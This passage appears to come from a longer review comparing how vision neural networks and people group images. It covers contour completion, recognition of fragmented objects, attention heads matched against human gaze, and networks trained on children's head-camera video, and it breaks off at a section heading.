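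The networks' weak preference for convexity looks similar to people's preference in pictures with few regions. Wagemans and colleagues report an experiment by Peterson and Salvagio (2008) in which people saw the convex regions as figures on 57 percent of trials when the picture had two regions and 89 percent when it had eight. In *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences in an individual*, the control participants chose the convex side 55.7 percent of the time, which was not significantly above chance. The networks' pictures also had a single curved border between figure and ground, and the networks' median score was 63.2 percent. The human results are percentages of trials and the network result is a percentage of patches, so they are only loosely comparable.

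Peterson and Salvagio's result suggests a stricter test. In people, adding regions strengthened the preference for convexity only when all the concave regions had the same colour, regardless of the colours of the convex regions. Researchers could show networks the same displays with two, four, six and eight regions and see whether the networks' preference for convexity grows under the same conditions. A network would not obviously learn that pattern from photographs of single, centred objects, so finding it would be better evidence of human-like organisation than another high score on surroundedness.

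## Completing and continuing contours: where the Gestalt comparison is mixed

The regions in the figure-ground tests all had complete borders. Gestalt psychologists also studied pictures in which part of a border is missing but people still see the whole shape. Many image networks carry information about the missing contour in their patch vectors, and some can draw it, but most fail to recognise objects drawn in broken lines, even though people name these objects easily.

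### Three displays with missing contours

Closure is the tendency to see a complete shape in incomplete parts. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs each have a wedge missing. When the missing wedges face one another, people see a white triangle lying on top of the discs, with edges that run across blank paper. The triangle disappears if the discs are turned so that the wedges no longer face one another.

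Good continuation is the tendency to see pieces that line up as one line. A straight line with a gap in the middle still looks like one line, but shifting one half sideways makes it look like two.

Contour integration joins many short strokes into an outline. If an artist draws a frying pan in separate dashes, people still see a pan.

These displays are a stricter test of grouping than photographs, because a single patch contains so little information about the object. A patch halfway along the invisible edge of the Kanizsa triangle is plain white, like a patch in the corner of the page. If a network's vectors for the two differ by more than their positions explain, the difference must come from the discs. In a photograph of a dog, every patch of fur is a clue by itself. The pan is also a familiar object, but no single dash looks like part of a pan.

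### An early sceptical result

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks on displays for which psychologists already had human reaction times. One display starts with two diagonal lines that slope in opposite directions. Adding the same corner to both turns one into a triangle and the other into an open shape. The corner alone can't help tell the two pictures apart, but people find the odd picture among four much faster once the corner is added, apparently because they compare whole shapes. In the five sets with the strongest effect, the added part sped people up by 40 to 180 percent.

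Biscione and Bowers measured the distance between each network's activations for the two pictures, with and without the added part, and counted a larger distance with the added part as a grouping effect. Supervised convolutional networks came closest to people. In their output layer, adding dots that created a difference in proximity or alignment increased the distance, and the effect sizes followed the same order as in people. But only three of the 16 networks showed the effect on all five harder sets. ViTs were inconsistent, and the DINO networks tended to show the opposite effect.

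In nearly all the networks, the effect appeared only at the output, while the middle layers showed the reverse. Psychologists generally assume that grouping comes before recognition and helps it, so the networks clearly differed from people here.

However, the measure compares the activations of a whole layer, and a few strong directions can dominate such a comparison, as they did in DINOv3's affinity maps. When Biscione and Bowers switched from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity, the effects shrank and some reversed. The middle layers could therefore contain grouping information that neither measure detects.

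Later studies have mostly used more targeted measures, such as probes on pairs of patches and the images a masked model generates. They have also tested MAE, which was not among the 16 networks. Their more positive results therefore don't show that those 16 networks pass the tests they failed in 2022.

### What a masked model fills in

A masked model such as MAE outputs pixels, so researchers can hide the gap between two halves of a line and see what the model draws there. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that MAE usually drew a coherent line when the visible halves were aligned, but often drew a faint or displaced smear when one half was shifted sideways.

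A network could fill a gap in a contour just by extending whatever touches the gap. To test whether MAE does only this, the researchers hid one segment of a dashed contour, kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five more distant segments. The reconstruction changed, and in the examples shown it was generally weaker or more diffuse when the distant segments were out of line. In another display, dots formed a mirror-symmetric pattern with one dot hidden. Moving the hidden dot's visible partner by up to 12 pixels also moved the reconstructed dot. So MAE can use symmetry to fill in a missing part, even though symmetry hardly affected which region the probes trained on photographs labelled as figure.

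These are selected examples, and they involve no human observers. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar result in a different kind of network, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. After training on natural images, the model turned a row of separate striped elements into a continuous contour.

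In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory as the MAE line experiments, looked for the Kanizsa triangle inside MAE. They reduced the output of selected attention heads to three principal components and displayed these as colours. The blank triangle stood out from the background when the discs were aligned but not when they were misaligned, which makes it unlikely that the effect is just the smoothness found in any ViT. But the result depends on the choice of heads and was judged by eye, without a quantitative score.

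### Sensitivity to layout across training objectives

Li, Wen and colleagues built a test called DiSRT to compare networks with people. Each trial shows an original photograph and two altered versions that keep its local textures but scramble its layout. The task is to pick the odd one out, so guessing is right a third of the time. To make each altered version, they adjusted random noise until its features in a network had the same Gram matrix as the original's. This matrix compares feature channels, not patches, so it records which features occur together but not where.

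Thirty-two people saw the three images for 0.8 seconds. Most supervised networks did worse than the people. MAE and CLIP networks did much better than the supervised ones, and sometimes better than the people. DINOv2 scored well below MAE and CLIP, although its training set was much larger than MAE's. A convolutional network trained with masking also scored high, so the advantage doesn't require an attention mechanism.

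Fine-tuning these networks to classify ImageNet images lowered their scores. In a CLIP-trained ViT, scores dropped only in the last few layers, much as DeiT-III's object-focused attention faded in its later blocks. In one fine-tuned MAE-trained convolutional network, keeping only the strongest activations in some layers raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6.

DiSRT scores may partly reflect texture rather than layout. To save computation, Li, Wen and colleagues used 10 adjustment steps to approximate 100, so both altered images could contain leftover noise. A network could then pick out the original by its clean texture. Some early attention heads in supervised ViTs scored almost 100 percent, which would fit this explanation. The paper describes DiSRT as a test of a necessary condition for Gestalt grouping, not of grouping itself.

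### Continuity between neighbouring patches

*I Walk the Line* directly tests whether a continuous border helps a network bind patches together. Tartaglini and Lepori drew two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, on a plain background. They trained a quadratic probe to tell whether two patches came from the same blob, then tested it on new blobs and on scrambled ones. They scrambled the blobs either by rotating each patch in place or by shuffling the patches within the blob's area. Both methods break the border but keep the colours. They repeated the experiment with open curves.

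The table gives the best accuracy in any layer, in percent. The scrambled columns use whichever kind of scrambling gave the higher score.

| Network | Blobs | Scrambled blobs | Curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
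| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |
| DINO | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

All seven networks did better on intact shapes, whatever their training objective, which is the kind of agreement the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. However, continuity explains only part of their performance. When the border was broken, MAE kept about three quarters of its advantage over always giving the more common answer, which would be right 50.1 percent of the time. Nearness probably accounts for much of the remaining advantage. Some of the drop may also come from testing the probe on pictures unlike its training examples, since it learned only from intact blobs. Training a second probe on scrambled blobs would separate this effect from that of breaking the border.

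MAE's first place on blobs is surprising, given that the same kind of probe did poorly on MAE in photographs of scenes. The two results are compatible, because MAE may encode borders well but encode little about which differently textured regions belong together. A blob has one colour and a clean border, so following the border is enough to find it. A person in a photograph may have a dark coat, a pale face and a striped scarf, and continuity alone doesn't join these into one object.

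Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the attention heads responsible. They slid one border patch in and out of line with its neighbours and measured how much attention the neighbours gave it. They divided this by the attention the same patch received after a rotation that broke the curve. In every trained network, some heads, mostly in the first four layers, gave much more attention to the aligned patch. The scores of individual heads on blobs, curves and ImageNet objects correlated at 0.66 on average. Untrained ViTs had no such heads beyond the first layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

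Replacing the top five heads with their average output usually reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer per network, this effect was typically larger than when random sets of heads were replaced. Tartaglini and Lepori call this evidence preliminary, and reporting the most selective layer makes it look stronger than reporting a layer chosen beforehand would.

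### Editing how a network completes a shape

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner tried to change how BEiT completes a shape by adjusting a single attention head. They made 10,000 pictures of a dark dart, a triangle with a notch cut into its base, and hid the notch. BEiT fills hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. Codes for dark patches would complete the triangle and make the shape convex, while codes for white patches would restore the notch. BEiT reliably favoured the triangle.

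Each attention head adds a vector to the running total for a patch, and the network's choice depends on the final total. Arnold and Gröbner could therefore score each head separately:

score of a head = its support for the dark codes − its support for the white codes

The running total stayed close to neutral until the last layer, where it turned towards dark. One head in the first layer, L0H9, pushed weakly towards dark from the start, while a later head, L9H6, pushed towards white. Multiplying L0H9's output by 0.3 moved BEiT's predictions from closer to the triangle to closer to the dart. Most of the probe studies lack this kind of intervention on the network's own output.

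But it may not be an intervention on convexity. The hidden notch is a triangle, with two sides touching the dark shape and the third touching the white background. Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so the notch always borders more dark than white. A network that filled gaps with the most common neighbouring colour would complete the triangle every time without representing convexity.

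The position of L0H9 fits this simpler explanation. In the first layer, patches have not yet exchanged information, so a head there can easily pass on the darkness of other patches but has little access to the overall shape. A useful control would be to hide only a thin strip across the mouth of the notch. The strip would border mostly white, so copying its neighbours would keep the notch open, while a strong bias toward convex shapes would still close it. The experiment covers only one network and no human observers.

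Li, Lin and colleagues switched off the 32 heads, out of 128, that mattered most for completing contours in MAE's decoder, the part that draws the hidden patches. The error rose from 0.056 to 0.081, nearly the 0.082 of the intact network when the visible segments were out of line. But none of the 16 most important heads for this task were among the 16 most important for placing the edges of Kanizsa squares. The decoder therefore doesn't seem to have a single mechanism for completion that a researcher could find and adjust.

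### Changing the images a network learns from

If completion rules come from the structure of scenes, training on images with a different structure should change them. Li, Lin and colleagues continued training one copy of an MAE on 100,000 photographs and another on texforms, versions of the same photographs that keep much of the texture and coarse form but make objects unrecognisable.

The first test gave both copies 20 Kanizsa squares with straight or curved sides. Boundary F1, which is 1 when the drawn edges match the expected ones and 0 when none do, averaged 0.516 for the copy trained on photographs and 0.263 for the copy trained on texforms. Training on texforms might just teach a network to draw weak edges, so a second test is more informative. It used a cross with one arm hidden and a circle with one lobe hidden. Continuing the nearby edges gives a straight side or a smooth curve,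 while matching the rest of the shape gives another arm or lobe. The table shows the average error against each answer, and the lower number in each pair marks the answer the network came closer to.

| Network | Cross: straight side | Cross: matching arm | Circle: smooth curve | Circle: matching lobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAE | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| After photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
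| After texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 | 0.022 | 0.122 |

On the cross, the original MAE drew the missing arm and the texform copy left it out. This is good evidence that the network's use of global shape depends on coherent objects in its training images. It is less clear that the texform copy learned a rule of local continuation. Without the arm, the hidden area is mostly background, so spreading the background colour would also give a low error.

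Each condition had one training run. Both copies started from a network that could already complete shapes, so the experiment shows what maintains the tendency but not how a network first acquires it. Since both copies had the same masking task, the result suggests that completion reflects regularities in the images and not only the task, which bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### Recognising objects from fragments

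The largest comparison with people tests how well networks recognize objects from broken contours. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on everyday objects such as pans, boots and bananas. They replaced each outline with either short strokes that followed its direction or round dots with no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12 to 100 percent of the most that would fit along the outline without overlapping. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time.

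Lonnqvist and colleagues could test some networks directly because those networks already output ImageNet labels. They also trained a linear readout for every network on 120 fragmented pictures per condition. The percentage accuracies below come from the lines they fitted to the results of people and of publicly available pre-trained networks.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks with trained readout | Networks answering directly |
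|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 25 | 7 |
| 35% | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| 100% | 83 | 44 | 15 |

With few fragments, people are no better than networks with a trained readout. The difference is in how much they gain from more. Doubling the number of fragments adds about 20 points for people, 6 for networks with a readout and 3 for networks without one. (The paper's introduction puts networks barely above chance at 35 percent even with a readout, but the fitted line is at about four times chance.)

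Both people and networks did better with strokes than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference "integration bias" and take it as a sign that the viewer uses the direction of the fragments. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the bias averaged 7.8 points for ViTs and 10.1 for convolutional networks.

Accuracy correlated strongly with training set size (0.81 across all 1,038 networks) and more weakly with computation per image (0.33). Architecture mattered less than either. Networks came close to human accuracy only with training sets of about five billion images. Without any extra training, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, was nearly as accurate as people.

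These correlations mix contour integration with general ability. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 of the networks themselves, some on as few as 500 images, and a network trained on so few images will recognise very little. The correlation of 0.59 between training-set size and integration bias has a similar problem, because a network that guesses on both strokes and dots can't show a difference between them. The largest datasets also tend to come with captions, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the training objective.

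### Do networks lack the principle, or are the pictures too unfamiliar?

Networks may fail on fragmented objects because they have no general tendency to join aligned pieces. Alternatively, they may have this tendency, but it breaks down because dashes on a blank background look very different from the photographs they were trained on.

Unfamiliarity clearly affects performance. Training a readout on 120 examples raised the average accuracy of ViTs from 16 to 34 percent. Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of it. These networks did better on fragmented objects and developed an integration bias, but were slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs.

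Yet unfamiliarity in general can't be the whole explanation. Most networks did about as well as people on complete outlines, which also look nothing like photographs. The photograph-trained probes in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* worked on enclosed abstract shapes filled with random textures. And a network that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained only on complete outlines had no integration bias, so practice with line drawings was not enough. Much of the accuracy disappears between a complete outline and the densest row of fragments, where the gaps are smallest. (A control with a red background made no difference, but changing the colour barely makes the pictures more like photographs.)

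Results also depend on what a study measures. Probes on patches and MAE's reconstructions show that networks register alignment, often in early layers. The fragment task uses the network's final output, where alignment has to help identify a category. Supervised training often weakens object and layout information in late layers, so a network could join the dashes early on but make little use of the joined contour later. Applying the patch-pair probe to the same fragmented pans and boots would show whether the network fails to join the contour or joins it without using it.

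The results of training on fragments are also inconclusive so far, because ImageNet contains the tested categories. The small networks may have learned what a dashed pan looks like without learning to join dashes in general. Researchers could check this by leaving some categories out of the fragmented training images and testing the network on fragmented versions of them. If it recognised dashed boots after seeing only whole boots and other dashed objects, it would have learned something close to the human principle, and its earlier failure would be due more to its training images than to its architecture.

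## Human gaze compared with attention heads

Unlike contour tasks, eye tracking records where people look without requiring an answer from them. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared such recordings with the attention maps of 36 ViTs. In networks trained with DINO, some heads gave the most weight to places close to where adults looked, at least when the video showed people. Networks trained on labels were much further off. The match is evidence about what these heads find in a scene, but gaze is a poor measure of how a viewer groups a scene into objects.

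### The networks and the recordings

The team trained all 36 networks on ImageNet, half with DINO and half with labels. Each half had six networks with 4 layers, six with 8 and six with 12, and every layer had six attention heads.

The human data came from two earlier studies. In the first, 104 people watched a 77-second video made of 12 short clips from films and TV programmes, all with human characters. Half of the viewers had autism and half were typically developing, with 27 adults and 25 children in each group. In the second, 63 adults each watched about 40 of 200 half-minute film clips.

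To define gaze for a ViT, the team showed each network the video one frame at a time and took the class token's attention map from every head. They blurred each map slightly and used the point with the highest weight as that head's gaze position. Each head therefore produced a track of screen positions, as each person did.

### From gaze tracks to a single number

The distance between viewers i and j is the typical gap between their gaze positions at the same moment:

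dᵢⱼ = median over t of ‖vᵢ(t) − vⱼ(t)‖

where vᵢ(t) is the position of viewer i's gaze at time t. Suppose two people's gaze positions are 10, 12, 15, 300 and 320 pixels apart at five moments. The median is 15, so they count as close even though they looked at different things for two of the five moments.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then turns these distances into a map, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from a table of distances between its cities:

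1. Calculate the distance d for every pair of people.
2. Give each person a point, placed so that the straight-line distances between points match the values of d as closely as possible. The median of these points is the origin.
3. Calculate the distance from a head to every person. Keep the people's points fixed and find the point u for the head that minimises Σᵢ (‖uᵢ − u‖ − dᵢ)², where uᵢ is person i's point and dᵢ is the head's distance from that person.
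4. Measure how far u is from the origin. This is the head's MDS distance, and a small value means that its gaze is typical of people.

For example, if two people are 6 units apart, their points could be (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with the origin halfway between them. A head at a distance of 5 from both people fits exactly at (0, 4), so its MDS distance is 4. But (0, −4) would fit just as well. Two heads can therefore have the same score and attend to quite different things.

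The team drew their maps in two dimensions but measured the distances in 32, because two dimensions underestimated them by up to 9 percent.

### Which networks came close to people

For the main test, the team used the five best heads of each network. On the 77-second video, the MDS distances of the 12-layer DINO networks did not differ significantly from those of typical adults (p = 0.10). Every other group, including typical children and the shallower DINO networks, was significantly further from the origin than the adults. The supervised networks were further out than the DINO networks in all nine pairings of depths.

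The team also tested saliency models, which predict the parts of an image that draw the eye. GBVS, an older model built from hand-designed features such as colour, contrast and motion, was the furthest from people. Three recent models trained on recorded human gaze (SUM, MSI-Net and DeepGaze IIE) fell among the typical adults, though three models were too few for a statistical test. DINO therefore has no clear advantage over a model built to predict gaze, but it comes close without any gaze data. *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the team's preprint (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2024), does not include the three recent models.

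In the second dataset, the DINO networks were again close to the adults for the 120 clips of drama and other films with actors. They were further away for the 40 cartoons and furthest for the 40 documentary and nature clips, where GBVS came closer to people than it had in drama. The gaze-trained models stayed among the adults in all three genres.

Yamamoto and colleagues also report that heads' MDS distances on the first video correlated with their distances on the new clips, at 0.91 to 0.96 for drama and 0.79 to 0.91 for nature films. The relatively human-like heads were therefore mostly the same ones each time, but the correlation doesn't measure whether they stayed close to people, since it would be unchanged if every distance doubled.

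The match between DINO's attention heads and human gaze seems to depend on people being on screen. The poor match on nature films is unlikely to come from a lack of animals in DINO's training images. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the team found 388 with recognisable animal heads and faces but only 159 with any part of a human or human-like figure.

### Selected heads and the missing centre baseline

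A 12-layer network has 72 heads and a 4-layer network has only 24, so taking the best five heads favours the deeper networks. Some of the apparent benefit of depth could therefore come from having more heads to choose from.

The selection of heads can't explain the advantage of DINO over supervised training, because networks of equal depth had equal numbers of heads. The supervised networks also had larger distances when the team plotted all the heads layer by layer. But the claim that DINO networks match typical adults depends on the chosen heads, and the paper doesn't mention using a separate video to choose them. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, a study of captioning networks, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) handled this problem better by choosing each network's best head on some images and scoring it on others. Each network's best head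 was the same in all five rounds.

Viewers also tend to look at the middle of the screen, where directors and photographers often put the subject. An attention head that favoured the middle would match human gaze fairly well whatever the video showed. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, measured this effect on small photographs of single objects. On a standard measure, always looking at the centre gave an average distance of 702 from human gaze tracks. Their best trained network was less human-like, with a distance of 784.

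Yamamoto and colleagues did not include a baseline viewer that always looks at the centre. The subject's position varies more in film clips than in object photographs, so centre bias may be a smaller problem here, but it is hard to know without that baseline. They could also compare each head with the gaze of people watching a different clip. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a similar control, in which a ViT learns from human gaze maps paired with the wrong images. Any match with human gaze that remains after this mispairing can't come from what the image shows.

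### What a peak leaves out

Reducing a map to its highest point discards how widely the attention is spread. In Christian and colleagues' study, two of the captioning networks matched human gaze 81 to 89 percent as well as people matched one another. Yet these networks spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26. A network can therefore rank the same places highest as people do while giving them only slightly more attention than the rest.

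The peak of an attention map can also be an artefact. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports artefacts in the attention maps of DeiT-III, CLIP and DINOv2, caused by a few tokens with unusually large vectors. If one of these tokens gets the highest weight, the peak falls on an arbitrary spot even if the rest of the map follows the object. Yamamoto and colleagues did not test these three networks, and their blurring weakens isolated peaks. Anyone repeating the comparison with newer networks would have to check for artefacts first.

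Because the networks received single frames, they had no information about motion. In one six-second clip of two boys talking, the adults switched their gaze between the boys four times, almost in unison. The most human-like heads stayed mainly on the boy on the right, whose face was larger. The adults looked at that boy for more than half of the clip, so a head that never left him would still have a small median distance for the clip. The heads' preference for one boy over the other partly followed the adults' preference over time, with a correlation of 0.425.

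### No significant difference is not equivalence

A p-value of 0.10 means the test did not find a clear difference between the 12-layer DINO networks and typical adults. It doesn't show that the two are the same, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference.

The correction for multiple tests made it harder to claim a difference and therefore easier to report a match. The team used the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to reduce false claims of a difference. They compared typical adults with three other human groups, six groups of networks and GBVS. If the correction covered those ten comparisons, the original p-value was about 0.01, which would usually count as significant.

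To show equivalence, the team would have to decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as human-like, then show that the real difference is smaller. The spread among typical adults would be a natural threshold.

### Heads for faces, figures and backgrounds

The heads closest to human gaze were mostly in layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer DINO networks. The team pooled the heads from these layers with those from layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer networks, for a total of 144. They grouped the heads by the similarity of their whole attention maps, without using the human data. Three was the most common result across 24 statistical criteria for choosing the number of clusters.

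| Cluster | Heads | Where the attention goes | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 24 (17%) | Key points within figures, especially faces | Closest |
| G2 | 92 (64%) | Whole figures, with sharp contours | Intermediate |
| G3 | 28 (19%) | Background, including the edges of walls and ceilings | Furthest |

The G1 heads attended to faces for a median of 92 percent of viewing time, compared with 65 percent for typical adults. They attended to the eyes about as much as adults did (42 and 43 percent), but to the mouth much more (32 and 12 percent). They also tended to attend to animal faces.

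Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that DINO learned to detect faces because nearly half of ImageNet's photographs contain a human or animal face. A feature's presence or absence carries the most information, one bit, when the feature appears in half of all images. However, this is true of anything that appears in about half of them, so the argument doesn't explain why DINO would learn faces in particular. The supervised networks were trained on the same faces, so frequency alone can't explain why their attention was less human-like.

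The three clusters appear across separately trained networks, so the division is repeatable, but the networks are so closely related that this is only weak evidence of convergence. The team did not run the same cluster analysis on the supervised networks, so the division may not be specific to DINO.

### The link to figure-ground segregation

Yamamoto and colleagues identify G2 with the figure and G3 with the ground. They propose that G2 supplies candidate figures and G1 selects the centre of one. A typical figure-ground experiment has only one figure, but a natural scene often has several, and the viewer has to choose one to look at. The University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision* (2025) presents this three-part division as a possible extension of the two-part model of figure and ground, and quotes Yamamoto as saying that the division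 "closely reflects how human visual systems segment and interpret scenes."

The evidence for the proposal is thin. The paper shows G2's sharp contours in example images but does not score them against hand-drawn outlines. No experiment shows that G1 heads select among figures supplied by G2 heads, and the two kinds are often in the same layer, where they run in parallel. Researchers could test the idea by switching off the G2 heads in one layer and checking whether the G1 heads in the next still attend to the right face. The preprint mentions selectively disabling heads as future work.

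A small experiment with artificial pictures is more relevant to grouping. The team showed the networks five displays. In four, one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation, and in the fifth, a square differed from its background only in the direction of its hatching. The G1 and G2 heads highlighted the odd item in all five, including the hatched square, which GBVS missed. Mehrani and Tsotsos had earlier found that supervised ViTs lacked this "pop-out" response. Five pictures judged by eye are not much evidence, but a face detector alone could not have produced these maps.

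### Where people look and how they group

The three gaze-trained saliency models did not respond to the odd items in those pictures. They matched human gaze in every genre of film but did not mark a region that people readily see. The team suggests this is because the models had no gaze data for such displays. Whatever the cause, a model can closely match human gaze without grouping items as people do.

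Heads in the G2 cluster mark whole figures, so they carry the clearest information about which patches belong together, but heads in the G1 cluster score higher on similarity to human gaze. A person looking at a face still sees that the arms belong to the same body, whereas a head that puts all its weight on the face doesn't indicate where the body ends.

Gaze also depends on what the viewer wants to know. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, 27 people said what someone in a photograph was paying attention to, and 22 others described the whole scene. The two groups' average gaze maps correlated at only 0.658, even though the photographs were the same.

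Some of that shortfall comes from individual differences, since two people doing the same task correlated at only 0.272 or 0.248, depending on the task. The reliability of an average over n people who correlate at r is

n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

which gives 0.91 for one group and 0.88 for the other. If the task made no difference, the two averages should therefore have correlated at roughly √(0.91 × 0.88) ≈ 0.89. The observed 0.658 is well below this, so the task evidently changed where people looked, although the objects in the photographs were the same.

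Social interest has a similar effect. The participants with autism spread their gaze more broadly over the scenes than typical adults did, but that is not a reason to think they couldn't distinguish people from the background. Similarly, the difference between supervised networks' attention and human gaze is weak evidence that the networks don't represent objects. It fits better with the finding that objects fade from supervised attention maps in late layers while a probe can still decode them.

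### Are the more human-like maps more useful?

If gaze falls on the parts of a scene that matter most for recognition, a model that predicts gaze well should also identify useful places to look. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* by imitating saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes between points. They passed a photograph through DINO and combined the last layer's heads into one map, taking each patch's highest weight across the heads. They revealed a small square around the map's peak to a classifier, suppressed that area of the map and moved to the next peak, up to ten times.

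On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, DINO's maps gave around 5 percent higher accuracy at every step than those of GBVS or UNISAL. DINO did better even though UNISAL is a saliency model trained on human gaze and, according to earlier work that Dallain and colleagues cite, predicts gaze better than DINO does. GBVS started below UNISAL but had caught up after six saccades.

DINO had two advantages in this test, because the classifier was built on DINO and DINO's saccades revealed more of the image than UNISAL's. Dallain and colleagues removed both advantages in a second test by giving ResNet-50, a convolutional network, a single crop of 48 by 48 pixels, or 2.1 percent of the image. DINO's crops again gave the highest accuracy, followed by UNISAL's. GBVS's crops did better than random crops but worse than a crop of the centre.

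DINO's remaining advantage is that it learned from ImageNet, the source of the test photographs. Dallain and colleagues acknowledge that a saliency model trained on human gaze for ImageNet photographs might do as well as DINO. They also did not record anyone's gaze on the test photographs, so the claim that UNISAL is more human-like rests on other images.

Pan and colleagues measured accuracy and human-likeness on the same photographs, using networks that classify an image through a series of small windows. Their most accurate network classified 65.3 percent of images correctly and scored 0.006 on a measure of human-likeness that subtracts the centre baseline. The most human-like network classified 58.5 percent correctly and scored 0.029. Both human-likeness scores are low, but the ranking agrees with Dallain and colleagues' result.

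Neither study tests the face heads separately. Dallain and colleagues merged all the heads of layer 12, whereas the heads closest to human gaze were mostly in layers 9 and 10. Guiding the saccades with a single G1 head and then a single G2 head would show whether the most human-like attention in DINO is also the most informative for recognition. For many ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds, the face may well be the best place to look, but objects such as chairs have no face.

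## First-person video and moving objects: are the objects in the world or in the photographs?

Nearly every network discussed so far learned from photographs whose subjects people had chosen. The networks' objects could therefore match ours because of those choices, whether or not learners in general converge on the same objects.

This is the strongest rival to the natural abstraction hypothesis here, because it explains why the networks agree both with each other and with people. Testing it requires training images that nobody composed and, ideally, a definition of an object that doesn't depend on outlines people drew. Video from head-mounted cameras partly meets the first requirement, and defining objects by their motion could meet the second.

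### What two crops have in common

The argument is most persuasive for networks like DINO, which learn by matching crops. Suppose a photograph is divided into 10 × 10 squares and a dog on a lawn fills the middle 4 × 4. A large crop of 8 × 8 squares, or 64 percent of the image, can sit in nine positions. All nine contain the whole dog, but only one contains the top left square of lawn, so the chance that two random crops both contain that square is 1 in 81.

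The grass right around the dog is also in every crop, but grass appears in many photographs, so it does less to distinguish this one from the others. The easiest way to give the two crops the same distinctive output is to encode the dog.

A frame from a busy street might have a cyclist in the two leftmost columns and cars, pedestrians and shop fronts elsewhere. A crop contains the whole cyclist only if it starts at the first column, which happens one time in three. Two random crops both contain all of her one time in nine, and four times in nine one crop contains all of her while the other cuts her off or misses her. The middle 6 × 6 squares are still in every crop, but here they hold pieces of several things. The crops all reliably show a street, so encoding "street" lowers the loss, while separating the cyclist from the shop behind her does little to lower it.

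Real crops vary in size and shape, so these numbers are only illustrative. They imply that DINO should focus less on objects after training on cluttered scenes. This prediction doesn't apply directly to MAE, which doesn't compare crops, although framed photographs could shape what MAE learns in other ways.

### Video from children's head cameras

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 31 months. The recordings last 194 hours for child S, 141 for child A and 137 for child Y. They used DINO, MAE and a third label-free method, and DINO did best. They then compared DINO networks of the same size trained on different images. The table gives the average over nine tasks, relative to a network trained on all of ImageNet.

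| Training images | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children | 70.2 |
| Child S | 69.7 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A | 66.5 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y | 64.5 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

Seven of the nine tasks measure only recognition. The other two involve segmentation, but both start from outlines drawn by people, so neither shows how the network would divide a scene by itself. One trains a linear layer on the outlines, and the other gives the network an object's true outline in the first frame of a video and tests how well it follows the object.

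The attention maps are more direct evidence on that question. The network trained on video from child S attended less to objects and more to backgrounds and contours than the ImageNet network did, as the crop argument predicts. But DINO networks trained on 10 percent or 1 percent of ImageNet also focused less on objects, and those photographs were framed just as carefully as the rest.

Orhan and Lake suggest that a network needs to see objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. Child S's camera supplied about 3.5 million frames, roughly 27 times as many images as 10 percent of ImageNet, but they all came from one child's surroundings. The child-trained network's trouble ignoring backgrounds could therefore be due more to this lack of variety than to the lack of a photographer framing the objects. The comparison was also made by eye, on maps averaged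 over all heads, which mixes heads that follow objects with heads that don't.

They also argue that an innate ability to segment objects may be unnecessary, because their networks could locate categories such as cats and cars fairly well. But the location maps combine the networks' features with the weights of a classifier trained on labelled images, so they are not evidence of label-free segmentation.

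*Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports that networks trained on video clips learn more accurate and robust object representations than networks trained on the same footage as separate images. So some of the weakness of networks trained on footage from a child's perspective may come from discarding motion.

### Putting the framing back with gaze

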